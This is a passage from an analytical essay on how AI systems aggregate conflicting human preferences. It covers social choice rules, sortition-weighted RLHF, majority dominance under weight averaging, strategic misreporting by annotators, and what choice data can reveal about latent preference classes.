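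That is sensible advice for a designer, but it doesn't address the resident's complaint that nobody gave the agent the right to decide. Robinson comes closer when she considers an agent that only predicts which decisions people would accept. She thinks many would rightly be uneasy about living under it. The imaginary Dutch policy-maker is similar, because it relied on a model's predictions of which policies drivers would prefer.

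Baum and Slavkovik show how many moral choices a single decision can contain. In their example, a system must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the child but suppresses a historical document, while keeping it exposes the child but preserves both the document and the public's access to it. A system that counts the points in favour keeps the photograph, by two to one. If any point against an option rules it out, both options are ruled out. If only the most decisive consideration counts for each option, the two can be equally bad.

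A vote on the photograph would only move these choices into the design of the vote. The designers of the Dutch survey made such a choice when they asked about only four effects of road policy, so no driver could tell the AI that noise or air pollution mattered more. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to keep consulting the public, but to state their assumptions openly so that people can challenge and revise them.

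### The reply from social choice

Defenders of social choice answer that developers can't avoid it, because training a model on many people's feedback already applies a voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that choosing the rule deliberately would probably be fairer, give more accurate feedback on factual questions and win wider acceptance. These predictions are plausible, and the one about acceptance matters most for authority. But acceptance alone doesn't establish a right to rule, because people may accept a system only because they are used to it or have no alternative.

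The position paper also contains an example that helps the other side. It describes 23 voters who rank three options as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes on, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here breaks a majority cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, picks B. A designer can learn from social choice theory how each method behaves, but can't tell from the ballots which one to use. Baum and Slavkovik could accept nearly everything in the defenders' case, because both sides object to hidden rules. Making the rule open is a gain because it is then easier to contest, but the person who chose it still needs some authority to impose it.

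### Panels chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies are one possible source of authority. Organizers select the members by *sortition*, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Decisions then come from ordinary people who had no special claim to power and did not gain a majority by volunteering in large numbers.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. From 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. Their lottery applies the leximin rule to people's chances of selection. One version trains only on the panel's ratings and gives each member equal weight. The other keeps everyone's ratings and weights each person by their chance of selection.

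The models answered 3,000 questions built from 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write and vote on. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles. For the largest model, the panel version beat the one trained in the ordinary way on all the ratings in 62 percent of comparisons, and the weighted version did so in 52 percent.

The panel's larger lead is hard to credit to better representation, because Sana and colleagues proved that the weighted version's training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could have drawn. The extra gain probably comes from the particular panel drawn, or from training repeatedly on a much smaller set of ratings. The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from the United States.

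The method improves the choice of whose views count but doesn't change how those views are combined. A representative panel still has a majority, and training on its pooled ratings can still neglect the minority. The panel's members also never met, heard evidence or tried to persuade each other. Sana and colleagues themselves say that demographic representativeness is not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy.

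A panel that deliberated would have a stronger claim to speak for the public. Its members could question the list of options, which survey respondents can't do, and could ask for a different rule. But Robinson regards deliberation as only a first step. It may bring people closer together or leave them better informed, but any remaining disagreement still requires a vote, a compromise or some other rule.

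### Advising instead of deciding

The objection about authority is weaker when an agent only recommends a policy and an accountable official decides. Robinson notes that even an advisory system can affect people in morally significant ways. But the official can still reject the advice, and voters can remove the official.

An adviser also doesn't have to settle on one aggregation rule. It could report which of the three Dutch policies ranks first under each rule and which class would lose under that policy. A minister or a citizens' panel could then choose among the policies and defend the choice in public. If the minister approves every recommendation without looking at the alternatives, the agent is in effect making the decision.

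## When the largest class dominates

The weighted sum usually favours the largest class less than majority voting does but more than a random ballot does. How much it favours that class depends on the class's size, how sharply its preferences conflict with those of the other classes, whether the other classes agree with one another, and whether people report their preferences honestly.

### Averaging everyone's weights

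Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system for self-driving cars from 18.3 million answers that 1.3 million people had given on the Moral Machine website. It works in four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes, described by 23 features such as the number of girls or dogs and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
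2. Estimate how much weight each person gives to each feature, using a close relative of the logit model with a slightly different noise curve.
3. Average the weights over all the people, counting each person once.
4. In an emergency, score the possible outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest score.

The third step averages the models for speed, because a car can't consult 1.3 million of them in a split second. Averaging before the vote also determines the aggregation rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if every vote came from the averaged model, the Borda count and most other common voting rules would all choose the option with the highest average score.

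To test the averaging, they compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the winners of a Borda count over the individual models, which they approximated by sampling people at random. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. With two outcomes, the Borda count picks the majority's choice, so the test measures how often the average agrees with the majority, and a system that ignored minorities altogether would score 100 percent.

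The individual models were also rough, since the Moral Machine supplied about 14 answers per person for its 23 features. In a simulation with ten features, the method found the correct winner 84 percent of the time with 30 answers per person and 92 percent of the time with 100.

When utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the Dutch study, averaging people's weights leads to the same choices as adding up their utilities. Findings about one method therefore apply to the other.

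### Two groups that answer honestly

Feffer and colleagues worked out how this averaging treats a minority. They assumed two groups and gave everyone within a group the same weights. As with the angular mean, each group's weights form an arrow and the options differ evenly in every direction. The arrows have the same length, and a wider angle between them means more disputes. The angle is 90 degrees if the groups' wishes are unrelated.

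The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows and closer to the majority's. If both groups report honestly, the minority's share of the disputes is

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

Suppose 65 percent of residents care only about journey time and 35 percent only about safety, so their arrows are 90 degrees apart. The average arrow puts a weight of 0.65 on time and 0.35 on safety, so it is 28.3 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 28.3/90, or 31 percent, of the disputes. The table applies the formula to other cases.

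| Angle between the groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes won by a 35% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 35% | 20% |
| 60° | 33% | 34% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 27% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 18% | 6% |
| 170° | 94% | 7% | 2% |

When the groups want similar things, they have few disputes, and the minority wins almost exactly its proportional share of them. As their preferences move apart, disputes become more common and the minority wins a smaller fraction of them. Over 1,000 comparisons, a 35 percent minority wins 157 disputes when the groups' preferences are 90 degrees apart. At 150 degrees, there are 333 more disputes, but the minority wins only 149 in total.

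A 35 percent minority wins a dispute only if the difference between the options matters at least 1.86 times as much to each of its members as to each member of the majority, since 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. When one group cares about time and the other about safety, this happens fairly often, because a road may be much safer and only slightly slower. When the groups want opposite things, the difference matters nearly as much to one group as to the other in every dispute, so the majority wins.

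A defender of the weighted sum can accept all of this, because under these assumptions the minority loses the disputes in which total utility favours the majority, and counting wins treats trivial and grave disputes alike. But the formula undermines the common reassurance that averaging gives everybody some influence. If the groups are exactly opposed, the minority's answers shorten the average preference vector without changing its direction, so they change no decision.

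### When people misreport

Averaging also rewards dishonesty. Suppose 80 percent of residents care only about time and 20 percent only about safety. If everyone reports honestly, the average weights are 0.8 for time and 0.2 for safety. But if the majority residents report weights of 0.97 for time and −0.25 for safety, as if they slightly preferred dangerous roads, the average safety weight is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, and the agent considers only time.

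Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can cancel any report from the minority in this way, because it has more total weight. They then looked for *pure equilibria*, pairs of fixed reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. If the majority loses any dispute, it can do better by changing its report, so the majority wins every dispute in every pure equilibrium.

The minority's power is much more limited. If α is its share of the population, it can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α). This limit is 33 degrees for a 35 percent minority and 14 degrees for a 20 percent minority. The next table gives the minority's share of disputes, calculated for this report from these results.

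| Minority and angle | Both groups honest | Only the minority misreports | Both misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, 90° apart | 31% | 36% | 0% |
| 35%, 150° apart | 18% | 22% | No pure equilibrium |
| 20%, 90° apart | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| 20%, 150° apart | 6% | 10% | 0% |

A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is smaller than 180 degrees minus the largest turn that the minority can cause. The limit is about 166 degrees for a 20 percent minority, 147 for a 35 percent one and 106 for a 49 percent one. Beyond the limit, neither group settles on a report. The majority tilts its report away from the minority to cancel the minority's pull, but the groups are so nearly opposed that this carries the majority's report past the exact opposite of what the minority wants. The minority then does better by pulling from the other side, so the majority has to tilt back, and the cycle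 repeats. Feffer and colleagues did not work out who would win such a contest, so their finding that the majority takes everything doesn't cover conflicts between the most opposed groups, especially groups of similar size.

They argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, since each could work out the best report from the group sizes and the direction of the average. This seems to expect too much of survey respondents. One person in a million barely moves the average and has little reason to do the geometry, and a survey that runs only once gives nobody a chance to respond to the other side. An organized campaign, which a minority can also run, is a more likely source of trouble.

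In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which a single dishonest annotator makes the result of RLHF almost as bad as possible for the group, even though the method maximizes the annotators' average reward. She disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. This works when the feature happens to accompany the answers she wants. For example, she might insist on bullet points if the only answers with bullet points are those that share her politics.

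In the model used by Feffer and colleagues, one dishonest person among a hundred could turn the average by only 0.6 degrees. The worst case is much worse because the options are no longer spread evenly, so a small push on an irrelevant feature can change the choice.

### Why the median doesn't help

An obvious defence against exaggeration is to use the *coordinate-wise median* instead of the average. It takes the middle reported weight for each feature separately. A resident whose reported weight for safety is already above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher one. Feffer and colleagues note that the median removes the incentive to lie in their two-group model.

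Even when everyone reports honestly, if 65 percent of people report the same weights, the median weight for every feature is theirs. In the Dutch case, the median weights would be exactly those of the largest class, so that class would win every dispute, as it does under majority voting.

Kleine Buening and colleagues are more hopeful about medians. They first proved that, with k annotators, any RLHF method that fully removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, produce only 1/k of the achievable average welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

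They then proposed taking the median of the annotators' estimated weights and choosing cautiously within the margin of error. If a policy can deliver any combination of features, this method gives annotators little incentive to lie, and its results approach the best achievable average welfare as the numbers of annotators and answers grow. That guarantee can hold only where the median and the average favour much the same policies, which they may not do with blocs of 65 and 35 percent. The median resists manipulation by ignoring how far the minority's wishes are from the majority's, but a compromise would have to reflect those wishes.

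### Relaxing the assumptions

The percentages in the honest case depend on an even spread of options. In the earlier example, 65 percent care about time and 35 percent care about safety. The minority never wins if every dispute offers equal amounts of time and safety, but it always wins if planners propose only large safety gains for a small loss of time. Whoever draws up the options can therefore affect how often a minority wins more than a considerable change in its size would.

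Classes may also disagree less often over real options than the angles between their weights suggest. In a new calculation, the weights of the three Dutch classes are between 51 and 57 degrees apart. If the options were evenly spread, each pair of classes would disagree on 34 to 38 of the 120 pairs of policies, but they actually disagree on 28 to 33.

The assumption of equal arrow lengths matters because a group with longer arrows has more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues did not scale their respondents' weights to the same length before averaging. If the 35 percent who care about safety had weights twice as long as the majority's, they would win 52 percent of the disputes when the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart. In the Dutch estimates the lengths are similar, so they explain little of the outcome.

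Disagreement within a group also shortens its average arrow. If half of the 65 percent majority pointed 40 degrees to one side of the group's average direction and half pointed 40 degrees to the other, the average arrow would be only 77 percent as long as if they all agreed. Internal disagreement can therefore leave a majority with less influence than its size suggests and a united minority with more.

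The restriction to two groups matters most for an agent that works with latent classes, because the largest class may not be a majority. In the four-country survey on AI ethics, the largest class had 47 percent of the respondents. If the other classes all submitted the same report, they would together outweigh the largest class, which could no longer cancel whatever they reported.

Small classes also benefit from one another when nobody acts strategically. In the Dutch case, neither small class wins a dispute alone, but together they often outweigh the largest class. One can measure how much each small class depends on the other by removing one from the weighted sum and recounting the disputes won.

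| Small class | Disputes with the largest class | Won if the other small class is removed | Won with all three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (14%) | 28 | 2 | 10 |
| Middle-sized (22%) | 33 | 7 | 10 |

The smallest class gains the most. The share of disputes it wins against the largest class rises from 7 to 36 percent, which is more than the middle-sized class wins against the largest, even though the smallest class has fewer members. So how often a small class wins can depend more on its allies than on its size. A model with only two groups can't show this, because neither group has a possible ally.

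The smallest class sides with the middle-sized class only on some questions. The middle-sized class could win a few disputes against the largest class on its own, such as the one between policies 14 and 13. But it loses that dispute when the smallest class is included, because policy 14 raises tax and the smallest class sides with the largest.

### Evidence from trained models

The clearest evidence from language-model experiments on the effect of group size comes from Chakraborty and colleagues. They trained a single reward model on pooled data, and it predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately as that group's share of the data fell. Other researchers now design their methods assuming that pooled data will favour the larger group. *PAFO* (2026), for example, treats a reward model trained on mixed data as the majority's model, then trains a copy further on the minority's data to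 serve the minority.

Kim and colleagues measured how far the results depart from proportionality. They point out that when opinion is almost evenly split between two responses, a tiny shift can completely reverse the behaviour of a model trained only to maximize reward.

Their alternative relies on the fact that an option's share of first choices can't exceed the share of people who prefer it to its toughest rival. It calculates this upper limit for every option, then chooses each option with probability proportional to its limit. In one test, they used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and sampled 100,000 comparisons per run. In others, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and compared the results with those of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

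The win rate in the table is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a baseline, which was either a random film or an answer from the original model. The proportionality score is the probability that the method chooses a group's favourite divided by that group's share of the population, taken for the group with the lowest ratio. A score of 1 is fully proportional, and 0 means the method never chooses some group's favourite.

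| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional method | 62% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional method | 76% | 0.14 |
| Writing style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
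| Writing style | Proportional method | 84% | 0.50 |

The film and colour tests show that the standard methods can shut out whole groups while pleasing most people most of the time, and that a fairer division means many fewer wins. The two tests on written answers are less informative. GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and sorted the trained models' answers by group, which Kim and colleagues think blurred the differences.

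They also found that a group that misreported its film preferences could, on average, raise the chance of its favourite by 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under a version of their own method that leans slightly more towards popular options.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, a simulation study from August 2026, seems at first to offer more evidence of majority dominance. It used 60 simulated raters in three groups, one preferring concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical, formal answers. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, following their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time. The researchers trained one simple reward model on data from three quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. They then sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate model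 on each.

| Group (the researchers' label) | Accuracy of the pooled model | Accuracy of separate models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The paper concludes that pooling lets majority preferences dominate, but each of the three groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The pooled model served one group better for some other reason, perhaps chance or how the three preferences happened to overlap. Testing used a quarter of the 971 comparisons, or only about 80 per group, so each group's percentage has a standard error of between five and six points.

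The simulation shows that pooling can fail badly even when the groups are the same size. The pooled model predicted the raters' choices less accurately than a coin toss would have. The separate models did much better, even though the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well. Because the researchers programmed the conflict into the raters, the experiment shows that a single model can fail under such a conflict, but not how often real annotators disagree in this way. With three equal groups, it also can't measure the effect of group size.

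Evidence from real annotators is consistent with the experiments that varied group size. Gârbacea cites two studies in which models mispredicted annotators with minority views even when they captured the majority's views well. In both studies, the disagreement reflected real differences in preference rather than careless labelling.

Gârbacea adds that the harm accumulates for a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and style. How many people this affects depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose 65 percent of users share the majority preference on each of the three, and the model always follows the majority. If the three preferences are unrelated, the model goes against at least one preference for 73 percent of users, but against all three for only 4 percent. If the same people are in the minority each time, it goes against all three for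 35 percent.

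## What choice data can reveal about the classes

Every aggregation rule uses certain facts about people, and an agent that learns from choices may not have them. Adding up utilities makes sense only if a utility of 9 means the same thing in every class. Rules that work class by class also depend on finding the right classes.

### Strong preferences or consistent choices

A logit model can't measure the noise in people's choices separately from their utilities. It assumes the same amount of noise for everybody, so if the members of one class choose more consistently than other people, the model gives them larger coefficients. It therefore estimates

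estimated utility = scale × utility

where the *scale* is larger for people whose choices are less noisy.

In the earlier road example, a member of the journey-time class valued the faster road 1.4 more than the safer one and chose it 80 percent of the time. Suppose another resident trades time against injuries at the same rate but hurries through the survey, so she picks the faster road only 67 percent of the time. Her coefficients in the model are then half as large, and the gap between the roads is 0.7. A careful resident with half as much at stake would have the same coefficients. A longer survey wouldn't distinguish these two residents, because they have the same probability of making every choice.

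In the Dutch case, the weighted sum's ranking of policy 11 (cheap and fast, with more injuries) above policy 7 (safe, but expensive and slow) depends on how the classes' utilities are scaled. After weighting by class share, the two smaller classes together favor policy 11 by 1.54, and the largest class favors policy 7 by 0.81. Multiplying the largest class's utilities by 1.91 would produce a tie, and any larger factor would put policy 7 ahead. In the model, multiplying by 1.91 would raise the chance that a member of that class picks policy 7 over policy 11 from 78 to 92 percent. If those commuters answered less carefully than the others, the published figures understate how much the policies matter to them. Policy 12's first place is less sensitive to scale, because policy 11 would overtake it only if the middle-sized class's utilities were multiplied by about five.

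Dividing each class's utilities by its own tax coefficient converts them into money and cancels the scale. By a new calculation from the coefficients that Martinho and colleagues published, policy 11 is worth about €580 a year more than policy 7 to a member of the smallest class and €1,170 more to a member of the middle-sized one. To a member of the largest class, policy 7 is worth about €390 more. Policy 11 still wins after weighting by class share, because its gains average about €330 per commuter and its losses about €250. But this method assumes that a euro matters equally to everyone, so the people who mind losing money least, often the better off, get the most influence.

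Scale can also create classes that don't differ in what they want. Sawtooth Software's manual page *Scale Constraints* warns that latent-class programs sometimes form groups that differ mainly in how noisily they answer. Magidson (2018) lists this confusion as a practical problem with the standard method, along with the BIC's tendency to favour too many classes. He recommends *scale-adjusted* latent-class models, in which each person belongs to a preference class, which sets the ratios between her coefficients, and a scale class, which multiplies them all by one factor. The careful and the hurried resident would then share a preference class and differ only in scale class.

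The Dutch classes differ in more than scale, because they weight taxes and travel time in different proportions. The smallest class weights the tax change about 21 times as heavily as the change in travel time, the largest about three times as heavily, and the middle-sized class 0.6 times as heavily.

A scale-adjusted model still can't distinguish carelessness from indifference as the cause of a low scale. It also can't establish that the utilities of a safety class and a low-tax class are in the same units, because it can compare two groups' scales only where their preferences have the same proportions. Any comparison across preference classes comes from an assumption built into the model.

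### Opposed classes or indifferent people

Suppose residents split 50–50 on every pair of roads the agent could build. Perhaps nobody cares which road it builds, or perhaps half the residents want exactly the opposite of what the other half want, in which case the decision matters a great deal. If the two halves have the same coefficients with opposite signs, residents split evenly on every pair, however large the coefficients are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, uses an example of this kind to prove that single comparisons from any number of people may not reveal the classes.

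Letting each person choose from three options solves the problem. For example, half the residents might assign a utility of 2 to a fast road, 0 to a middling road and −2 to a safe road, while the other half assign the reverse.

| Population | Fast road | Middling road | Safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The middling road loses support in the divided population because it is almost nobody's favourite. It would still get half the choices in a pairwise comparison with either of the other roads.

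Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier economics theorem that one choice per person among at least three options is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, utilities that are weighted sums of features, options that vary widely enough, and no link between a person's preferences and the options they see. Outside the special case where one class's preferences are the exact opposite of another's, binary comparisons can also in principle distinguish different mixtures under the same linear model, but only through small differences in the percentages.

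The EM-DPO algorithm applies expectation-maximization to language models. It trains one copy of a model for each suspected class and estimates each annotator's class from how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices. A second procedure combines the copies into one model by repeatedly raising the weight of the classes with the most regret and retraining the shared model.

To test the theory, the researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and simulated users who each made one choice between phrases describing a person. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its preferences.

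| Training | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models with known membership | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known class membership remained. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in each answer, since picking one phrase from three gives two comparisons instead of one.

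In a second test, based on opinion polls from four countries, each simulated user answered 32 questions. EM-DPO predicted preferences hardly better than one model for everyone, with an average accuracy of 73.5 percent against 73.0. The procedure for combining the models had a larger effect, cutting the largest regret of any group from 3.18 to 1.73 in the poll test and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality test. The personality test had only three personalities but reports results for four groups, so the algorithm apparently found these groups itself. Regret calculated for such groups would not reveal errors in the grouping.

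The other way to find classes is to use repeated choices by the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons reveal one person's coefficients, but the number needed grows with the number of coefficients. The Dutch survey asked only yes-or-no questions, but each commuter answered 16 of them, a favorable number for a model with five coefficients per class. A reward model may use thousands of features, and no annotator will answer that many comparisons.

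### Three meanings of a split vote

A divided result can also come from people who have no preference and answer only because the survey makes them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separated three quantities for any question:

- the overall lean towards one option
- persistent disagreement, or how much people differ in their own average answers
- the share of responses that are really ties, refusals or "can't compare"

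A proof shows that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the overall share of choices each option receives, not the mix of preferences behind it. In the earlier road example, 62 percent of choices favoured the faster road because 70 percent of residents leaned towards it and 30 percent leaned away. The same figure could come from identical residents who each pick the faster road 62 percent of the time, or from a population in which 24 percent always choose it and the other 76 percent toss a coin.

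A developer should consider serving the groups separately in the first case, could average out the noise in the second, and should ask a better question in the third.

Asking people the same question twice reveals persistent disagreement among them. In the two-class population, two residents give different answers 47 percent of the time, but one resident asked twice contradicts herself only 32 percent of the time. If all residents wavered in the same way, both figures would be 47 percent. Allowing people to abstain reveals the third quantity, and an agent needs both repeated questions and the option to abstain to learn all three. The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first, so people who remember what they said would look more divided than they are. The researchers tested their methods only on simulated data built from their own proofs.

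Data that record only the winner also don't show whether people would have accepted the loser. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may reasonably date to 1957 (the independence of Malaya) or 1963 (the formation of Malaysia). They asked 20 Malaysians to mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval.

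That figure supports collecting approvals, which turn-taking rules need, but it is weak evidence of groups with distinct points of view. Participants approved 65 percent of all answers. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers approved by a majority.

### Why comparisons don't reveal average welfare

Anonymous comparisons, even in unlimited numbers, can mislead an agent that doesn't care about classes and only wants the option with the highest average utility. In both regions below, 62 percent of choices favour the faster road. The middle columns show each group's utility for the faster road minus its utility for the safer one.

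| | 70% of residents | 30% of residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region | +1.4 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Second region | +2.05 | −8 | −1.0 |

The percentages are the same in both regions, even though an agent should build the faster road in the first and the safer one in the second. This happens because the logit curve flattens as the utility gap between the options grows. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50 to 55 percent, while widening it from 4 to 8 raises the chance only from 98 to nearly 100 percent. Making an already strong preference much stronger therefore barely changes the percentages.

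*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from choice data without information about the annotators. A standard reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, so its ranking depends on which alternatives annotators saw. The researchers estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking by win rate, and for 136 it could change the winner.

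One study examined two repairs for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The less demanding repair needs two answers from each annotator. Knowing which answers came from the same person makes it possible to estimate how much people differ and to correct approximately for the curve. In a simulation, this correction brought the trained model closer to the one that maximizes average reward.

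The other repair is to ask a member of every type about each pair and keep only the unanimous answers. Suppose one type prefers the first response by 2 and another prefers the second by 1. Both choose the first response 24 percent of the time and both choose the second 9 percent of the time. The ratio of the unrounded figures is 2.7, or e^(2 − 1), so the unanimous cases give the sum of the two preferences exactly. But the method discards the other 68 percent of cases, where the types disagree. With ten types who all choose at random, only one case in 512 would be unanimous.

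Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods. With more than three types, any training loss of this kind that yields the right answer with unlimited data must leave out every case of disagreement. A developer can avoid the trade-off by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data but takes more computing and requires knowing who belongs to which type.

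In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, training on unanimous answers raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for directly trained models. The researchers resampled each question until the types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra answers they collected and discarded.

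They also argue that the average is the natural target because comparisons don't determine each type's zero point. Where the zero is set can change which option max-min or the Nash product selects, but not how a weighted sum ranks the options. This is a good objection to using max-min or the Nash product on comparisons between chatbot answers. It is weaker when people also compare each option with a meaningful fallback, as the Dutch commuters did with the status quo.

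### How much welfare an agent can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage by a method's *distortion*, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is worst. (Brodkey and colleagues apply a similar ratio to each group separately.) Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same scale, *c*. At *c* = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 percent of comparisons.

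If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

when there are many options. At *c* = 5 this is 2.53, so an agent may deliver only about 40 percent of the achievable welfare.

In a population like the one the proof uses, one special option has a utility of 1 for 20 percent of people and 0 for the rest. Every other option has a utility of 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the majority. The minority nearly always picks the special option, while the majority rejects it only 62 percent of the time because its preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits almost exactly 50–50, and the agent can't tell which option is special, even though the special option's average utility is 0.20, 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

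The next table gives the bounds at *c* = 5 for the main training methods. The last column applies when developers keep the model close to the original during training, as they normally do.

| Method | Free to change the model | Must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 2.53 and 6.42 | Can grow exponentially with *c*, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

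RLHF does badly in the last column when annotators mostly compare responses with one that the model can rarely give. Suppose 97 percent of people assign a utility of 0.2 to response A, 0 to response B and 1 to response C, while the other 3 percent assign 1 to B and 0 to both A and C. At *c* = 5, B beats C in 3.6 percent of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2 percent, so the reward model scores B above A if nearly all comparisons involve C. If the original model almost never produces C, training pushes it towards B, even though 71 percent of people would choose A over B and A's average utility is more than six times B's.

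These bounds are worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare existing systems lose. They also assume that everyone has the same scale, which sets aside the first problem in this section. But they do show that inconsistency is useful to the agent. The minimum distortion rises with *c* because wavering shows that a person's preference is weak, and the agent loses that information when people always pick their favourite.

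### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, proposed a way to recover the average preference without tracking annotators. They showed that, if the differences between options follow a bell curve, standard reward learning averages people's coefficients but gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable. Their formula implies that as a person's utilities grow, her weight shrinks at about the same rate, so her influence levels off and she still gets one vote per comparison. This is milder than their own conclusion, that standard reward learning ignores the most certain people in the limit.

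The *sign estimator* uses a loss that counts only whether the scores put each pair in the order the annotator chose. It therefore follows the majority in each pair as far as one set of scores can, much like the Kemeny loss. Aouad and colleagues proved that the majority prefers the option with higher average utility if preferences are symmetric around their average. For latent classes, this means every class needs an equally large class at the same distance on the opposite side of the average. A mixed logit with a bell-shaped distribution of preferences meets this condition automatically.

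With three unequal classes, the sign estimator can contradict the weighted sum of utilities it is supposed to recover. In the researchers' opening example, 70 percent of people gain 1 from an option and the rest lose much more. If the minority loses 3, average utility falls by 0.2, but 53 percent of choices favour the option, so the sign estimator would recommend it. In the Dutch case, the three-class model predicts that about 51 percent of commuters would choose policy 7 over policy 11, even though the weighted sum favours policy 11.

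The sign estimator did better in a test where preferences weren't exactly symmetric. Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real Americans and had GPT-4o-mini estimate their preferences between chatbot answers. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreements with the true average from about 12 to 8 percent of pairs. It also beat expectation-maximization with two, three or five classes, even though expectation-maximization used records of who had made each choice. Splitting the sample into more classes made the estimates worse, probably because each class had less data. But the simulated people were fairly similar. Their chances of preferring an answer differed by ten percentage points on average, so the test provides little evidence about a small class with intense and unusual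 wishes.

The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions than the standard method on real human feedback. The estimator needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

### The data each rule needs

| Rule | What the agent must know | Data that can supply it |
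|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority or Borda count | How often people choose each option over each other one | Anonymous comparisons, with the pairs sampled evenly for the Borda count |
| Random ballot | First choices | One choice per person from the full list |
| My favourite theory | The classes, their shares and their rankings | Several choices per person, or choices among three or more options |
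| Turn-taking | What each person approves of and how often she has won | Approvals linked to the same person over time |
| Nash product | The classes and their gains over a fallback, in any units | Data on the classes that include choices against the fallback |
| Weighted sum or min-max regret | The classes and their utilities in shared units | Data on the classes, plus evidence from outside the choices about how the units compare |
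| Max-min | The same, with shared zero points | All of the above, plus a defensible zero point |

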